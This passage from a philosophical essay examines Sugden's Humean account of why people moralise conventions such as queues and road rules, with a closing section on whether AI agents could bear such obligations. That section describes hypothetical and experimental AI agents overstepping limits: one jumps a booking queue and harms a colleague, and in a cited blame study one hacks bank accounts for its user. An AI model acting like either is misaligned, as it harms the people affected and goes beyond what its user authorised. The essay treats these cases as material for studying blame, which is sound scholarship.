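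### Harm that authority seems to excuse

Kelly and colleagues noticed that nearly all the harmful acts in these studies were things that happen in a playground, even when the participants were psychopathic murderers in prison. They wanted to know whether people would give the same answers about harms that adults inflict, so they recruited 1,635 adults through websites and showed each two versions of the same story. After each version, participants said whether the act was OK and rated how bad it was from 0 to 9.

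In one story, a sergeant trains American commandos in simulated interrogations, where he threatens and physically abuses them, often leaving bruises or injuries that last a week or more. In one version, the Pentagon has prohibited the abuse and his superiors have told him not to do it. In the other, the Pentagon has not prohibited it and his superiors have said it is acceptable. Nine per cent of participants thought the abuse was OK when it was prohibited, compared with 58 per cent when it was allowed.

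Five other stories varied permission in the same way. The last column below is the second figure minus the first, which gives the minimum share of all participants who condemned the act when it was prohibited but accepted it when it wasn't.

| Act | OK when prohibited | OK when not prohibited | Condemned it only when prohibited (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Abusing military trainees** | 9% | 58% | 49% |
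| **Hitting** | 14% | 52% | 38% |
| **A teacher spanking a pupil** | 5% | 44% | 39% |
| **Whipping** | 6% | 22% | 16% |
| **Abusing prisoners** | 1% | 15% | 14% |
| **Pulling hair** | 4% | 14% | 10% |

Time and place mattered as well. Many participants thought it was OK for a ship's officer to give a drunken sailor five lashes 300 years ago, when most navies did it, but not in 2004. Eleven per cent said slavery was OK in ancient Greece and Rome, and 7 per cent said it was OK in the American South. Kelly and colleagues call this difference dramatic, but about nine participants in ten rejected slavery in both places.

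The figures on permission are more impressive, but they may not mean that authority can excuse a moral wrong. Someone who accepts spanking where the law allows it may never have thought spanking wrong in itself, and may object only to a teacher who breaks the law and defies the principal. Permission can also change what happens to the victim. Commandos who join a course that openly includes rough interrogations know roughly what to expect, and the training may help them later. The order in which people read the two versions also affected their answers to most of the stories, and Kelly and colleagues say it is unclear how to interpret this.

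Later studies have not settled the matter. Daniel Fessler, Clark Barrett and colleagues found that people in seven societies judged harmful acts less bad if they had happened long ago or far away. Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa replied that moral judgements are not parochial when injustice is involved. There is also evidence that people can give the moral pattern of answers without seeing any harm. When Renatas Berniūnas and colleagues asked people in Mongolia and China about acts such as cleaning a toilet with the national flag, participants often said that an act harmed nobody but still judged it wrong whatever the authorities said. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is "very much an open question" whether the answers occur together reliably enough to identify moral judgements.

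This uncertainty helps Sugden only a little. If people's judgements about whipping and spanking depend on what is usual or permitted, then the same dependence in drivers' judgements about the bridge is weak evidence that they don't regard the first-on rule as moral. But if we can't reliably identify moral judgements with these questions, we can't use them to confirm that conventions have moral force either.

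### A Humean reading of the evidence

In *Is there a distinction between morality and convention?* (2008), a working paper published as a book chapter in 2010, Sugden reviews psychological research on the claim that even small children distinguish universal moral rules from relative conventional ones. This claim seems to contradict Humean theories, in which, he explains, ideas of justice and reciprocity originate in conventions that people first used, for nonmoral reasons, to settle conflicts of interest. Sugden argues that the research, properly understood, is compatible with a Humean account of morality.

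Psychologists count stealing as a moral violation, along with hitting, and Kelly and colleagues also mention breaking promises. A follower of Hume could point out that Hume thought the rules against stealing and breaking promises came from conventions. A four-year-old may say that it would be wrong to steal another child's toy even if the teacher allowed it. Hume's theory doesn't require her to know how rules of property arose, because he was explaining where such rules came from, whereas the experimenters were studying what people think of them now.

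A single judgement can also combine a universal rule with a local convention. In the Yorkshire fishing village, taking driftwood was theft if it was in a pile with two stones on top, but not if it was loose. A villager could believe that theft is wrong everywhere and also know that two stones don't mark ownership on another beach. Turiel's wording allows for this, since he held that moral rules apply to everyone "in similar circumstances". If local practice is one of those circumstances, even the first-on rule can be stated universally, as "it is wrong to push in wherever drivers let the nearer car go first".

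(Turiel's category of convention is also wider than it sounds. In *Morality, convention and conventional morality* (2017), Joseph Heath argues that Turiel claims much less than philosophers have supposed. Turiel puts much of what they have traditionally called morality on the side of convention, or in a broad area between the two.)

But this reply makes universality too easy. The pyjama rule could be made universal in the same way, as the rule that one should not wear pyjamas where people disapprove of them. Sugden needs a reason to treat the bridge differently from the pyjamas, and the obvious one is that pushing in harms somebody.

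### Why pushing in is a harm

Dubreuil (2011), in *Moraliser les conventions*, argues that conventions normally make possible harms that would not exist without them. In his view, conventions depend on context because context shapes what people expect, sets the reference points from which they measure gains and losses, and helps onlookers judge whether anyone has been harmed and how seriously. He rejects the view that moral norms bind us because of what they are in themselves, while conventions depend on our attitude to a particular social context.

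The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whom Dubreuil cites, found that people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from some starting point, called a reference point. People generally mind a loss more than they would enjoy an equal gain.

A queue illustrates the argument. Suppose a baker takes two minutes to serve each customer. Six people are standing in line, and the first is about to order when a seventh comes in. If he joins the back, he will wait twelve minutes. If he walks to the front, he saves those twelve minutes and each of the others waits two minutes longer, so the total waiting time is the same. But each of the six is two minutes worse off than she had good reason to expect.

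Now suppose that customers at this bakery never queue. They stand around the counter, and the baker serves whoever catches his eye. The seventh man happens to catch it as soon as he comes in. The others still wait two minutes while he buys his bread, but nobody had any reason to expect to be ahead of him. Somebody had to go first, and whoever it was would have delayed the rest by just as long. They might envy his luck, but they would have no cause to resent him. (If he elbowed his way to the counter, they would resent the elbowing, which is wrong whether or not there is a queue.)

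The queue also shows how onlookers infer harm. A passer-by who sees a man walk straight to the counter can't tell whether he is pushing in, collecting an order or joining his wife. Regular customers probably can, because they know how the shop works. Sugden thinks onlookers sympathise with a victim when they follow the practice themselves, but in this example they may only need to understand it.

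Many writers consider queueing a matter of convention. *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms* lists it among "so-called 'conventional' activities", along with the preparation of food. The philosopher Neil Levy groups queue-jumping with double-parking, as an offence usually much less serious than a moral wrong. Turiel's questions seem to support this view, since most people would surely say that there is nothing wrong with going straight to the counter if the baker has announced that his shop has no queue, or if nobody in the country queues.

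Suppose six people are in line at a bakery and the baker calls his cousin to the front. The six will probably resent both of them, even though the cousin has permission from the person in charge. The baker could abolish the queue by telling customers beforehand that he will serve them in some other order, but he can't so easily excuse a breach while people are still relying on the queue. An experimenter who asks "What if there were no rule?" removes the expectation along with the rule, so the answer doesn't show whether people think authority can permit someone to disappoint that expectation.

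Edward Royzman, Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, distinguish intrinsically harmful acts from acts that do harm only because of norms that people could change by agreement. Torturing a puppy would still harm it if everyone approved, whereas wearing pyjamas to school might upset onlookers, but not if everyone thought it was fine. The researchers also tested how readily people reflect on their first intuitions. Those with lower scores were more likely to say that wearing pyjamas to work would be wrong even in a culture where everyone had agreed to allow it. Some people may therefore treat conventions as moral because they don't fully imagine the norms being different.

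By this distinction, pushing into a queue and wearing pyjamas both do only contingent harm, but the harms are contingent in different ways. Pyjamas upset colleagues only if they already think pyjamas improper. Losing two minutes matters to a customer whatever she thinks about queueing, and the convention determines only that she should have been able to count on having them. Sugden's argument therefore applies to the queue and not to the pyjamas. This also answers the objection that harm presupposes a moral baseline, at least in this case, because her loss can be measured by what she had reason to expect.

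### What "moral" has to mean

The philosopher William Frankena pointed out that "moral" can be the opposite of "immoral" or of "nonmoral". Sugden uses it in the second sense. He thinks that people's belief in a duty to follow conventions is a moral belief, rather than a legal or aesthetic one, whether or not it is true.

Philosophers tried for decades to define moral judgements in this sense but never agreed. Some required moral rules to override all others. The first-on rule would fail that test, since hardly any driver thinks it matters more than getting a sick child to hospital. Others suggested that breaking a moral rule brings reproach from one's neighbours, but so does breaking many dress codes. Southwood, in *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, finds serious difficulties with accounts based on either the form or the content of a principle.

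Bicchieri and the social theorist Jon Elster instead classify norms by how much a person's willingness to comply depends on what others do and expect. The first-on rule, which drivers follow only because others do, would then count as social rather than moral. Dubreuil and Grégoire (2013), in *Are moral norms distinct from social norms?*, recommend abandoning both classifications because both miss features of norms that affect how people behave. The queue gives this criticism some support. A customer waits her turn only because others do, but her complaint against someone who pushes in is about what he did to her.

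*Moral Accountability and Social Norms* argues that moral and social norms overlap to a large extent. It holds that resentment is fitting only when people can reasonably expect one another to recognise the demands they make. They often can't expect this when a demand doesn't depend on a social practice, but a shared norm makes it possible. This claim is stronger than Sugden needs, because it concerns when resentment is fitting, while he explains only why people feel it.

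Sugden is wrong about the first-on rule if a moral rule must bind people whatever their neighbours do, and nobody who uses the bridge would claim that it binds in this way. Counting every rule that people enforce by disapproval as moral would make him right, but it would also make rules about pyjamas moral. His claim is both true and interesting only if "moral" has a meaning between these two. For a rule to be moral in this sense, people must condemn a breach because of what it does to somebody who was relying on the convention, even when they have nothing at stake themselves. They must also think that a person in authority can't excuse the breach merely by giving permission.

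An obligation of this kind lasts only as long as the practice does. If the baker starts handing out numbered tickets next Monday, customers will no longer have to stand in line. The obligation could still be a moral one, even though it ends so easily. A debtor's obligation ends as soon as the lender forgives the debt, and few people doubt that repaying a loan is a moral matter.

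## Does the explanation support morality or undermine it?

Suppose that experiments confirm Sugden's psychological account, and a man who drives over the narrow bridge every day reads the results. He learns that his belief that the car farther from the bridge ought to wait came from resentment. He might conclude that he now knows why the rule is binding, or that it isn't binding. Philosophers call an explanation of a belief *debunking* if it gives a reason to doubt the belief, and *vindicating* if it leaves the belief justified or strengthens it.

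### The case for doubt

Someone who thinks that Sugden's explanation is debunking can argue as follows.

1. People believe that one ought to follow a convention because they expect others to follow it, resent harmful breaches and sympathise with the victims.
2. This explains the belief completely, without assuming that anyone really ought to conform.
3. The same process would have led people to moralise a different rule, or an unfair one, if that rule had become established instead.
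4. So the process would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
5. Anyone who learns this about a belief should give it up unless he has some other support for it.
6. People who learn where their belief about a convention comes from should therefore give it up, unless they have some other support for it.

The philosopher Richard Joyce makes a similar argument about natural selection in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006). He imagines a pill that makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo. Suppose you believe this and then find out that somebody once slipped you the pill. You haven't learned that Napoleon won, but you no longer have a reason to think he lost, so you should have no opinion until you look at some evidence. Joyce thinks our moral beliefs are in a similar position.

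Sharon Street's *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006) argues against realists, who think that some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes are. Natural selection has influenced what people value, and Street asks realists whether this influence had anything to do with the facts about value. If it didn't, our values could be even roughly right only by an extraordinary coincidence. If it did, realists must claim that our ancestors had more descendants because they could perceive those facts. Street thinks it much more likely that certain attitudes made people behave in ways that helped them to reproduce. A realist about conventions has to answer the same question about resentment. Street gives up realism but still thinks that some things are valuable. She holds that what is valuable depends on what people value, which puts her closer to Hume than to Joyce.

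J. L. Mackie reached a more drastic conclusion in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). He thought that people who make ordinary moral judgements claim an authority for them that doesn't depend on anybody's attitudes, and that nothing has such authority, so the judgements are false. This view is called *error theory*. Mackie pointed out that moral codes vary widely between societies. He thought this was easier to explain if people approve of the way of life they are used to than if they all perceive the same values, often badly. He also thought that objective values would be unlike anything else we know of, and that we would need a special faculty to detect them.

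Sugden's account would help Mackie explain how nearly everybody could make the same mistake. People get angry on one another's behalf and then take the wrongness to be a feature of the act itself. But the account alone could not establish error theory, just as finding out about the pill doesn't show that Napoleon won. Mackie also didn't want people to give up moral rules. Verbeek borrows his distinction between "broad" morality, which guides a person's whole life, and "narrow" morality, the more limited rules that allow people to coordinate and cooperate. The first-on rule belongs to narrow morality, which Mackie thought people need even if it has no objective authority.

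Some philosophers doubt that it matters whether moral principles explain anything. Milo (1995) reports in *Contractarian Constructivism* that Geoffrey Sayre-McCord and David Copp consider any explanatory role of moral principles incidental to their main function, and think it could not justify them as guides to action. On this view, we should not expect "the farther car ought to wait" to explain what drivers believe. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who relies only on the second premise, though it doesn't tell us what does justify the principle.

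The step from the third premise to the fourth is weaker than it looks. The drivers at the crossroads could easily have come to give priority to cars from the right, but then they would have believed that one ought to give way to those cars, and that belief might have been just as true. Similarly, a woman who believes that market day is Monday would have believed it was Saturday if the town had settled on Saturday, and she would have been right either way.

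Unfair conventions raise a more serious problem for the view that the explanation supports morality. The process that leads drivers to condemn someone who pushes in at the bridge could also lead slave-owners to condemn a neighbour who sheltered a runaway, and hardly anyone now thinks the neighbour did wrong. So shared resentment among people who follow a rule is not a reliable sign that they ought to follow it. Anyone who relies on that resentment to show that the driver did wrong needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

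When another driver pushes in, the driver who has to brake was relying on a clear road and is worse off for it. Perhaps this both causes his resentment and makes pushing in wrong, in which case it is no coincidence that people resent what is wrong. This is a good answer for anyone who already accepts a duty not to let down people who reasonably rely on them. Street would object that this answer uses one moral belief to check another, and a debunker will ask where the belief in that duty came from.

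### "What more need one ask?"

Hume's followers can deny that the belief is about anything beyond the feelings. Sugden quotes Hume's view that the only matter of fact about vice is the "feeling or sentiment of blame" we have when we consider it. On this view, explaining why drivers blame somebody who pushes in also explains the obligation, because the obligation consists of nothing more than such feelings. A debunker who says that the explanation leaves out the obligation is making the same mistake as someone who learns why a joke makes everybody laugh and thinks its funniness is still unexplained.

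Sugden uses this view against Vanderschraaf. He compares philosophers who ask what justice really is to the European explorers who set out to investigate the interior of Africa after others had mapped its coast. Sugden thinks that these philosophers, unlike the explorers, merely presuppose that there is something there to investigate. He ends with the workers whose sickness collection includes members who can never contribute. He asks "What more need one ask?" of this rule, since the workers have an interest in keeping to it and feel bound by it.

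One might ask whether the workers' feelings are good ones to have, since members of a group that excluded the vulnerable could be just as sure of theirs. If an obligation is only a feeling that people share, it is also hard to see what a lone critic could mean by saying "we all think this is fine, and we are wrong."

Hume thought that when people make moral judgements, they correct for their own position by adopting a general point of view, from which they consider everyone the conduct affects. On this account, the critic may mean that his neighbours would stop approving if they considered the people they have left out. This is still a claim about feelings, but it could be true even if he is the only person who currently disapproves.

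At the end of the *Treatise*, Hume also describes a way to test our moral sense by its own standards. It gains force, he writes, "when reflecting on itself, it approves of those principles, from whence it is deriv'd". Christine Korsgaard calls this reflective endorsement. You find out what causes your moral feelings, then judge that cause as you would anything else and see whether you approve of it. Hume expected his own theory to pass easily, because he had traced people's approval of justice to their sympathy with the public interest, and people generally admire such sympathy.

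Sugden made the test harder to pass when he replaced the public interest with resentment, which few people admire. The feelings of drivers at the bridge would probably still pass. The fisherman has no reason to be ashamed when he learns that he condemns pushy drivers because he can imagine having to brake himself. A slave-owner who condemned his neighbour would learn that he had sympathised with other owners and not with the runaway. He should find it hard to approve of his own feelings if he now thinks about the runaway as well, but he will see nothing wrong with them if his sympathy remains as narrow as it was.

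Hume's test gives the right result about slavery only if people have to consider everybody. Hume could say that considering everybody is part of what makes a judgement moral rather than personal, but Sugden's onlookers need to sympathise only with others who follow the same rule. An explanation can therefore account for the slave-owner's belief without justifying it.

Joyce could object that a second pill might make you pleased to have taken the first. Your belief about Napoleon would then survive reflection on its origin, but you would still have no evidence for it. The objection is fair if moral beliefs, like beliefs about Napoleon, are about something outside our feelings. If they aren't, surviving reflection may be all the support they could have.

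### Choosing a rule and keeping to it

Verbeek takes a middle position. He considers the objection that moral rules would be accidents if they were conventions, but a rule against murder could surely not have been otherwise. He replies that even the rule against murder varies in some respects, such as who counts as innocent and whether rulers are exempt. He also points out that chance can't produce just any rule.

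Hume's two farmers illustrate this. Verbeek gives them the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs, so in each season a farmer gets 2 if both help, 1 if neither does and 0 if he alone helps. Like Sugden, Verbeek considers rules under which a farmer who has let his neighbour down must make amends by helping him without getting help in return. The rule might require this for one season, or for two or more.

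Suppose that after each season there is a 90 per cent chance of another. A farmer who makes amends for *r* seasons gets nothing during that time and 2 a season afterwards, which is worth 20 × 0.9<sup>*r*</sup> on average. If he gives up on cooperation instead, he gets 1 a season, which is worth 10 on average. Six seasons of amends are therefore worth his while (10.6), but seven are not (9.6), so the custom could settle on any number from one to six. A man who stops after one season has made full amends if his village's number is one, but if it is four, his neighbour will resent him for stopping so soon, even though nothing about farming makes four the right number.

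Verbeek then considers a more ambitious reply, based on salience. In the late 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling asked students at Yale where they would go to meet somebody in New York if they hadn't arranged a place. A surprising number chose Grand Central Station. Other places would have worked as well, but the station stood out, or was *salient*. Lewis thought that if everybody knows an option is salient, and knows the others know it, each can work out what the others will probably do. Perhaps the outcome in which nobody commits murder is *morally* salient, because it is the only one in which nobody comes to harm. In that case it would be no accident that people settled on it.

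Verbeek argues that this reply leads to a dilemma over whether the moral salience of an outcome is a reason to choose it. If it is, people had a reason not to commit murder before they expected anything of one another, so they had no coordination problem and the rule is not a convention. If it is not, moral salience can only have influenced what people happened to expect. Nothing justified those first expectations, and people who found something else salient would have settled on a different rule, so the rule would be contingent after all.

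The first half of the dilemma seems to hold only if the moral reason is strong. Suppose two people can meet at a station or a church, and each gets 1 if they meet and nothing if they don't. One of them also feels that he ought to visit the church, and doing so is worth another 0.2 to him. He has a reason to go there whatever the other person does. But if he expects her at the station, he gets 1 by going to the station and only 0.2 by going to the church, so meeting at the station could still be a convention. The reply still fails, though, because people may settle on the morally worse option if the moral reason is weak, and they don't need a convention if it is as strong as the reason against murder.

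Verbeek's solution is to justify complying with the convention rather than the convention itself. Nobody can show that giving priority to cars from the left is the right rule at the crossroads, but now that everyone expects it, a driver from the right has an excellent reason to slow down. The distinction also helps with unfair rules. In the version of the hawk–dove game where blue always yields to red, a blue player has good reason to yield and equally good reason to want the rule abolished.

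In *Conventions, Norms and Law*, Verbeek defends this idea against an argument inspired by the anarchist William Godwin, who thought that governments could restrain people but were not entitled to their deference. According to the argument, a norm makes no difference to what you should do. If there is a better option than obeying, it would be irrational to obey, and if there isn't, you should do what the norm requires anyway. Verbeek answers that a convention consists of people's expectations of one another, and that these expectations make conforming the best option. Without them, the driver from the right would have no more reason to slow down than to keep going.

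This justifies the driver's action but not fully his belief. He should slow down because he might otherwise crash. In Verbeek's terms, a mere convention binds only hypothetically, because it gives reasons only to people with certain interests, such as travelling safely. But people who condemn a driver for pushing in would not accept "I had no interest in complying" as an excuse, and a diner who leaves without tipping may have no interest in complying. To explain why the diner should tip, Verbeek has to rely on trustworthiness and fairness, and a debunker can ask where those values came from too.

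Ken Binmore, an English economist and game theorist, argues in *Natural Justice* (2005) and his earlier two-volume *Game Theory and the Social Contract* that moral rules help people to select among equilibria. People who deal with one another repeatedly usually have many stable ways to divide the benefits, and they would waste a lot by fighting over which to use. For example, two farmers who share a stream could each take the water for half the week, or one could take it for five days and the other for two. Either arrangement can last if both farmers prefer it to a fight. Binmore thinks that standards of fairness evolved because they help people to settle on one arrangement, and that they have no authority beyond this.

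Verbeek counts both Binmore and Sugden among the evolutionary theorists for whom the question of rational justification does not arise. He thinks causal stories like theirs are of limited interest to moral philosophers who want to evaluate whole practices. This is a little unfair to Binmore, who thinks people can use their sense of fairness to compare the equilibrium they are in with others they could reach. With such a comparison, the farmer with two days of water might persuade his neighbours that the arrangement should change. But he can appeal only to standards his society has or could come to accept. If everyone there thought his family deserved less water, Binmore could not say they were wrong by some higher standard.

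### From explaining rules to recommending one

Sugden's 1986 book explained why people moralise their conventions, and did not recommend that they should. In *Normative judgments and spontaneous order*, a later paper on the economist Friedrich Hayek, Sugden (1993) asked whether there are any grounds for thinking that spontaneous orders have moral value. He rejected an argument from group selection. He thought that Hayek relied mainly on showing that particular orders, such as the market and the common law, help each person to pursue his own ends, whatever they are. Such an argument gives people a reason to value a rule for what it does for them, however it came about.

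In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden recommends his own rule, the Principle of Mutual Benefit. *Voluntary Interaction and the Principle of Mutual Benefit* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2023) gives a formal version, which applies to interactions that take place only if everyone involved chooses to enter them. Under this version, if it is common knowledge that people who enter an interaction almost always behave in a certain way, anyone who enters ought to behave that way too, as long as the others do.

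Isoni and colleagues give the example of a taxi ride in a city where drivers are normally courteous and passengers normally tip. Jane, a passenger, doesn't have to hail a taxi, and Joe, a driver, doesn't have to stop for her. But if both choose the ride, Joe ought to be courteous, and if he is, Jane ought to tip him. If he is rude, she owes him no tip. Isoni and colleagues argue that by choosing the ride, each signals to the other that they will act as drivers and passengers normally do. If Jane accepted Joe's courtesy and didn't tip, she would be acting against the commonly understood meaning of a signal she had freely given.

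Like Sugden's earlier theory, the principle starts with a regularity and people's well-grounded expectations about it. It can also ask people to act against their own interest. But it differs from the earlier theory in several respects:

| | Sugden's explanation of moral belief | Principle of Mutual Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **Conclusion** | People will believe that one ought to conform | One ought to conform |
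| **Must people have chosen to take part?** | No | Yes |
| **Does it cover tipping a taxi driver?** | Yes | Yes |
| **Does it cover the first-on rule at the bridge?** | Yes | No |

The principle does not apply to the bridge case because the two drivers never agreed to meet, and neither could have called the meeting off. It does not apply to slavery either, since slaves did not choose to enter it. Isoni and colleagues admit that social norms have a "dark side" and can perpetuate arbitrary inequalities. They think their principle mitigates this because it never requires people to follow the practices of an interaction they haven't chosen to enter.

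Choice is a limited safeguard, though. A waiter with no other prospect of work has formally chosen his job, however badly his employer customarily treats him. People can also agree to harm somebody else. Suppose two slave-owners voluntarily join a local arrangement for returning each other's runaways. As the principle stands, each ought to do his part, because the runaway is not a participant and so his interests don't count. To avoid this conclusion, Sugden would have to exclude interactions that wrong outsiders, which would require a moral judgement about what wrongs them.

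Even with this exclusion, the principle would not follow from the earlier theory. The theory predicts that Jane will come to believe she ought to tip. It doesn't give her a reason to tip if she has read Sugden and begun to wonder whether her belief is justified. *Hume and the Social Contract* makes a similar distinction between the reasons for following rules that contractarians look for and the motives that Hume describes. (Contractarians justify rules by showing that the people who live under them could agree to them.)

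Sugden offers a contractarian reason. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he explains that he is addressing individual citizens who are considering what would benefit them, not judging what matters morally from "some synoptic viewpoint". He compares his advice on markets to a pension adviser's. The adviser can tell a 30-year-old woman that a larger pension would benefit her without deciding whether she should eventually spend it on a world cruise or on her children. Similarly, Sugden can point out to Jane that she benefits from living in a city where people keep to the normal terms of the interactions they enter.

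Sugden (2009), in *Can a Humean be a Contractarian?*, had already argued that this approach is compatible with Hume's, because Hume's conventions are mutually advantageous and therefore resemble agreements. But Sugden's explanation of moral belief did not require mutual advantage, so he has to add that condition before he can recommend anything. He also can't assume that markets benefit everyone. Guala (2020), in *Behavioural Politics*, notes that Sugden advocates universal social insurance to ensure that all citizens enjoy the benefits of markets.

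Brennan and Kliemt suggest in *Sugden's community of advantage* that if Sugden makes no substantive assumptions, he risks adopting "a view from nowhere". He clearly needs a further assumption in Jane's case. She may agree that she is better off in a city where passengers tip, but she would be better off still if everyone else tipped and she didn't. To conclude that *she* ought to tip, she must also accept that people should keep to rules they want others to keep, or that they shouldn't go back on signals they have freely given. Most people would accept both, but they are moral premises, and neither follows from facts about resentment.

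The earlier theory can still support the recommendation by showing that people are likely to follow it, since most of them dislike being resented. This matters because citizens have little reason to agree on a rule that nobody will keep. Isoni and colleagues also report experiments in which people behaved differently before and after entering an interaction, as the principle implies.

### What people mean by "ought"

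The debunkers and the Humeans disagree mainly about what the driver at the bridge means when he says that the other car ought to have waited. He may be claiming an authority that doesn't depend on what anyone feels. Sugden's explanation doesn't support that claim, so the driver would need some other argument for it. But he may only be expressing a disapproval that he thinks people would share if they considered everyone affected. In that case he can accept Sugden's explanation of where his disapproval comes from without withdrawing his claim.

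The research on moral and conventional rules doesn't settle which he means. A child who says that hitting would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it shows that she doesn't think wrongness depends on the teacher's attitude, but she might still think it depends on people's attitudes in general. A more direct test would be to ask drivers whether pushing in would still be wrong if nobody, including the victims, minded it any more, even though the driver who brakes still lost half a minute that he was counting on.

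If most drivers said no, this would favour Hume. If they said yes, it would favour Mackie's account of what they mean, but less clearly, because they might be judging the imaginary drivers by the feelings they have now. Similarly, someone could say a joke would still be funny if everybody lost their sense of humour, without believing that its funniness is independent of human beings.

Seeing how people react to the explanation itself might reveal more. Experimenters could teach Sugden's theory to half of the regular drivers and give the other half an equally long description of how the first-on rule works. They could then ask both groups how angry they would be with someone who pushed in, and whether he would really have done wrong. If those who had learned the theory were as angry as the others but less willing to call it wrong, they had probably been claiming more than a shared feeling.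 The experimenters could repeat this with people who live by an unfair convention. If people naturally apply Hume's test, those who benefit from the unfair rule should lose more confidence than the drivers that breaking their rule is wrong.

Even if people do claim an independent authority for moral obligations, philosophers would still have to decide whether that claim is an essential part of what they mean. People went on talking about sunsets after they learned that the earth turns, and they were still right about when the sun would set. But when they stopped believing in magic, they concluded that there had never been any witches. Joyce thinks moral obligations are like witches, because an obligation with no authority over people who don't care about it would not be a moral obligation at all. A Humean thinks they are more like sunsets, and that people can still be right about their obligations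 after they stop believing in an independent authority.

For conventions, the Humean comparison seems better. The drivers at the bridge already know that their rule could have been different and that it would end if everybody stopped following it, yet they still condemn people who push in. If they learned that this condemnation began as resentment, they would have little to retract. People who think that murder would be wrong no matter how anyone felt would have more to retract if they learned the same about their belief. But Sugden's theory is about conventions, and the wrongness of murder does not seem to be one.

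## Could an AI system come under such obligations?

Twenty scientists share one microscope. The booking page lets anybody take any free slot, but by custom people who want the microscope add their names to a list and take slots in that order. Nobody wrote the rule down, and drawing lots each week would have worked as well. One of the scientists, Anna, now has an AI agent book for her. The agent, a program built on a language model, can carry out tasks on a computer without asking her about each step. One evening somebody cancels the next morning's slot. Ben is first on the list and has already prepared his samples, but Anna's agent takes the slot before he can.

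Ben will probably say that the agent should have waited its turn. At least three claims could be true here:

- People regard the agent as obliged. Ben and his colleagues think that it ought to have waited.
- The agent is obliged. It really ought to have waited, whatever they think.
- Its user or developer is obliged on its account. Anna, or the company that made the agent, ought to have made sure that it waited.

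Each can be true without the others. If a dog digs up a neighbour's roses, its owner owes the neighbour an apology, though hardly anyone thinks the dog had a duty to stay out. Ben could be furious with the agent and still be wrong to think it owed him anything.

### Conventions among language models

Sugden's argument starts with a regularity that almost everyone in a population follows. Anna's agent can take part in one by taking slots in order for several months. Groups of agents can also develop conventions without human participants. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), 24 agents met repeatedly in random pairs. Each agent in a pair picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five meetings, and its instructions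 didn't mention a larger group. With three of the four language models, the whole population had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round.

This is close to a convention in Lewis's sense, since any letter would have done and each agent did best by matching the rest. But Ashery and colleagues recorded only which letters the agents picked and whether they matched, so we can't tell what any agent thought another *ought* to pick. In a version with two letters, agents running on one model switched after a failed first meeting 97 per cent of the time, which is a sensible response to a wrong forecast. By contrast, a driver at the narrow bridge who has to brake for somebody pushing in doesn't conclude that he should start giving way to cars farther from the bridge. Still, the agents had no means of complaining about a partner, so the experiment couldn't have shown whether they would.

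Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, did ask about normative expectations. Twelve agents played for 20 rounds in groups of four. Each round, an agent had ten tokens and could put any number of them into a fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the group. An agent therefore lost 0.6 tokens for each token it gave, while the other three gained 1.2 between them. After every round, each agent privately reported what contribution it thought was typical and what it thought was socially acceptable. The reports grew more alike over time, though the agents agreed less about what was acceptable than about what was typical. With three of the four models, an agent that had given less than it called acceptable tended to give more in the next round.

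These reports look like normative expectations with some power to motivate, but the experimenters showed each agent its own answers before its next decision. Adding the questions raised contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 tokens, depending on the model. Muralidharan and colleagues warn that the answers depend on the prompt and are not direct evidence of anything inside the model. An agent that calls six tokens acceptable may only be producing the kind of text people write about sharing.

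Learning a norm also differs from being bound by it. *Reading the Room* (2026) investigates whether a language model can learn an arbitrary norm to join a group that helps only those who comply. A confidence trickster needs the same skill. He knows what his victims expect and what would anger them, and he may follow their customs perfectly until he robs them, without ever thinking he owes them anything. Conversely, a new colleague who has never heard of the list may still owe Ben the slot, even if her ignorance excuses her for taking it. So a test of what Anna's agent has learned cannot show whether it is obliged to wait.

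### Reliance, harm and deliberate choice

On Sugden's account, Ben can resent the agent only if he had good grounds to expect it to keep to the list. People seem willing to rely on machines in this way. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compares how 600 people in Japan and 604 in the United States played economic games with another person or an AI agent. In one game, the first player could end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player, who could then give both of them 70 or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. When the second player was an AI agent, 78 per cent of Americans and 79 per cent of Japanese left the decision to it, compared with 74 and 68 per cent when the second player was a person.

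The players knew about the AI only from the experimenters' description. Ben would have better grounds for his expectations if Anna's agent had already waited its turn thirty times.

The harm part of Sugden's argument applies to AI agents as easily as to people. Whether a person or an agent takes his slot, Ben loses his morning and perhaps his samples, and everybody who keeps to the list wants the agents to keep to it too.

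It is harder to say whether the breach was deliberate. If the agent had no access to the list, taking the slot was more like a car's brakes failing. But suppose it had read the list and written in its working notes that Ben was next and that the page would let anyone book. Then it had information about what Ben would lose when it took the slot. Philosophers disagree about whether a program can know or intend anything, but most people who judge such cases do so without settling that question. They seem to care a good deal about who chose the means.

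Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave about 160 people a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. The versions differed in how much the user had decided, and participants rated the blame of each from 0 to 100:

| Who decided | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
|---|---|---|
| **The user chose both the goal and the hacking** | 47 | 87 |
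| **The user asked for money, and the AI chose the hacking** | 74 | 50 |
| **The AI chose both** | 73 | 49 |

Once the AI had chosen the hacking, whether it had also chosen the goal made almost no difference to how people assigned blame. If people judge Anna's agent in the same way, they will blame it more than her when she asked only for an early slot, and blame her more when she told it to ignore the list. In a further study, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles of the human and the AI, and participants blamed the human more than the AI for the same decision. People may therefore treat a machine's choice as deliberate enough to blame, but less deliberate than a person's.

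These ratings are only indirect evidence for Sugden's mechanism, because participants can give a rating of 74 without feeling angry, and the study did not measure whether they were angry with the AI.

### Resenting a machine

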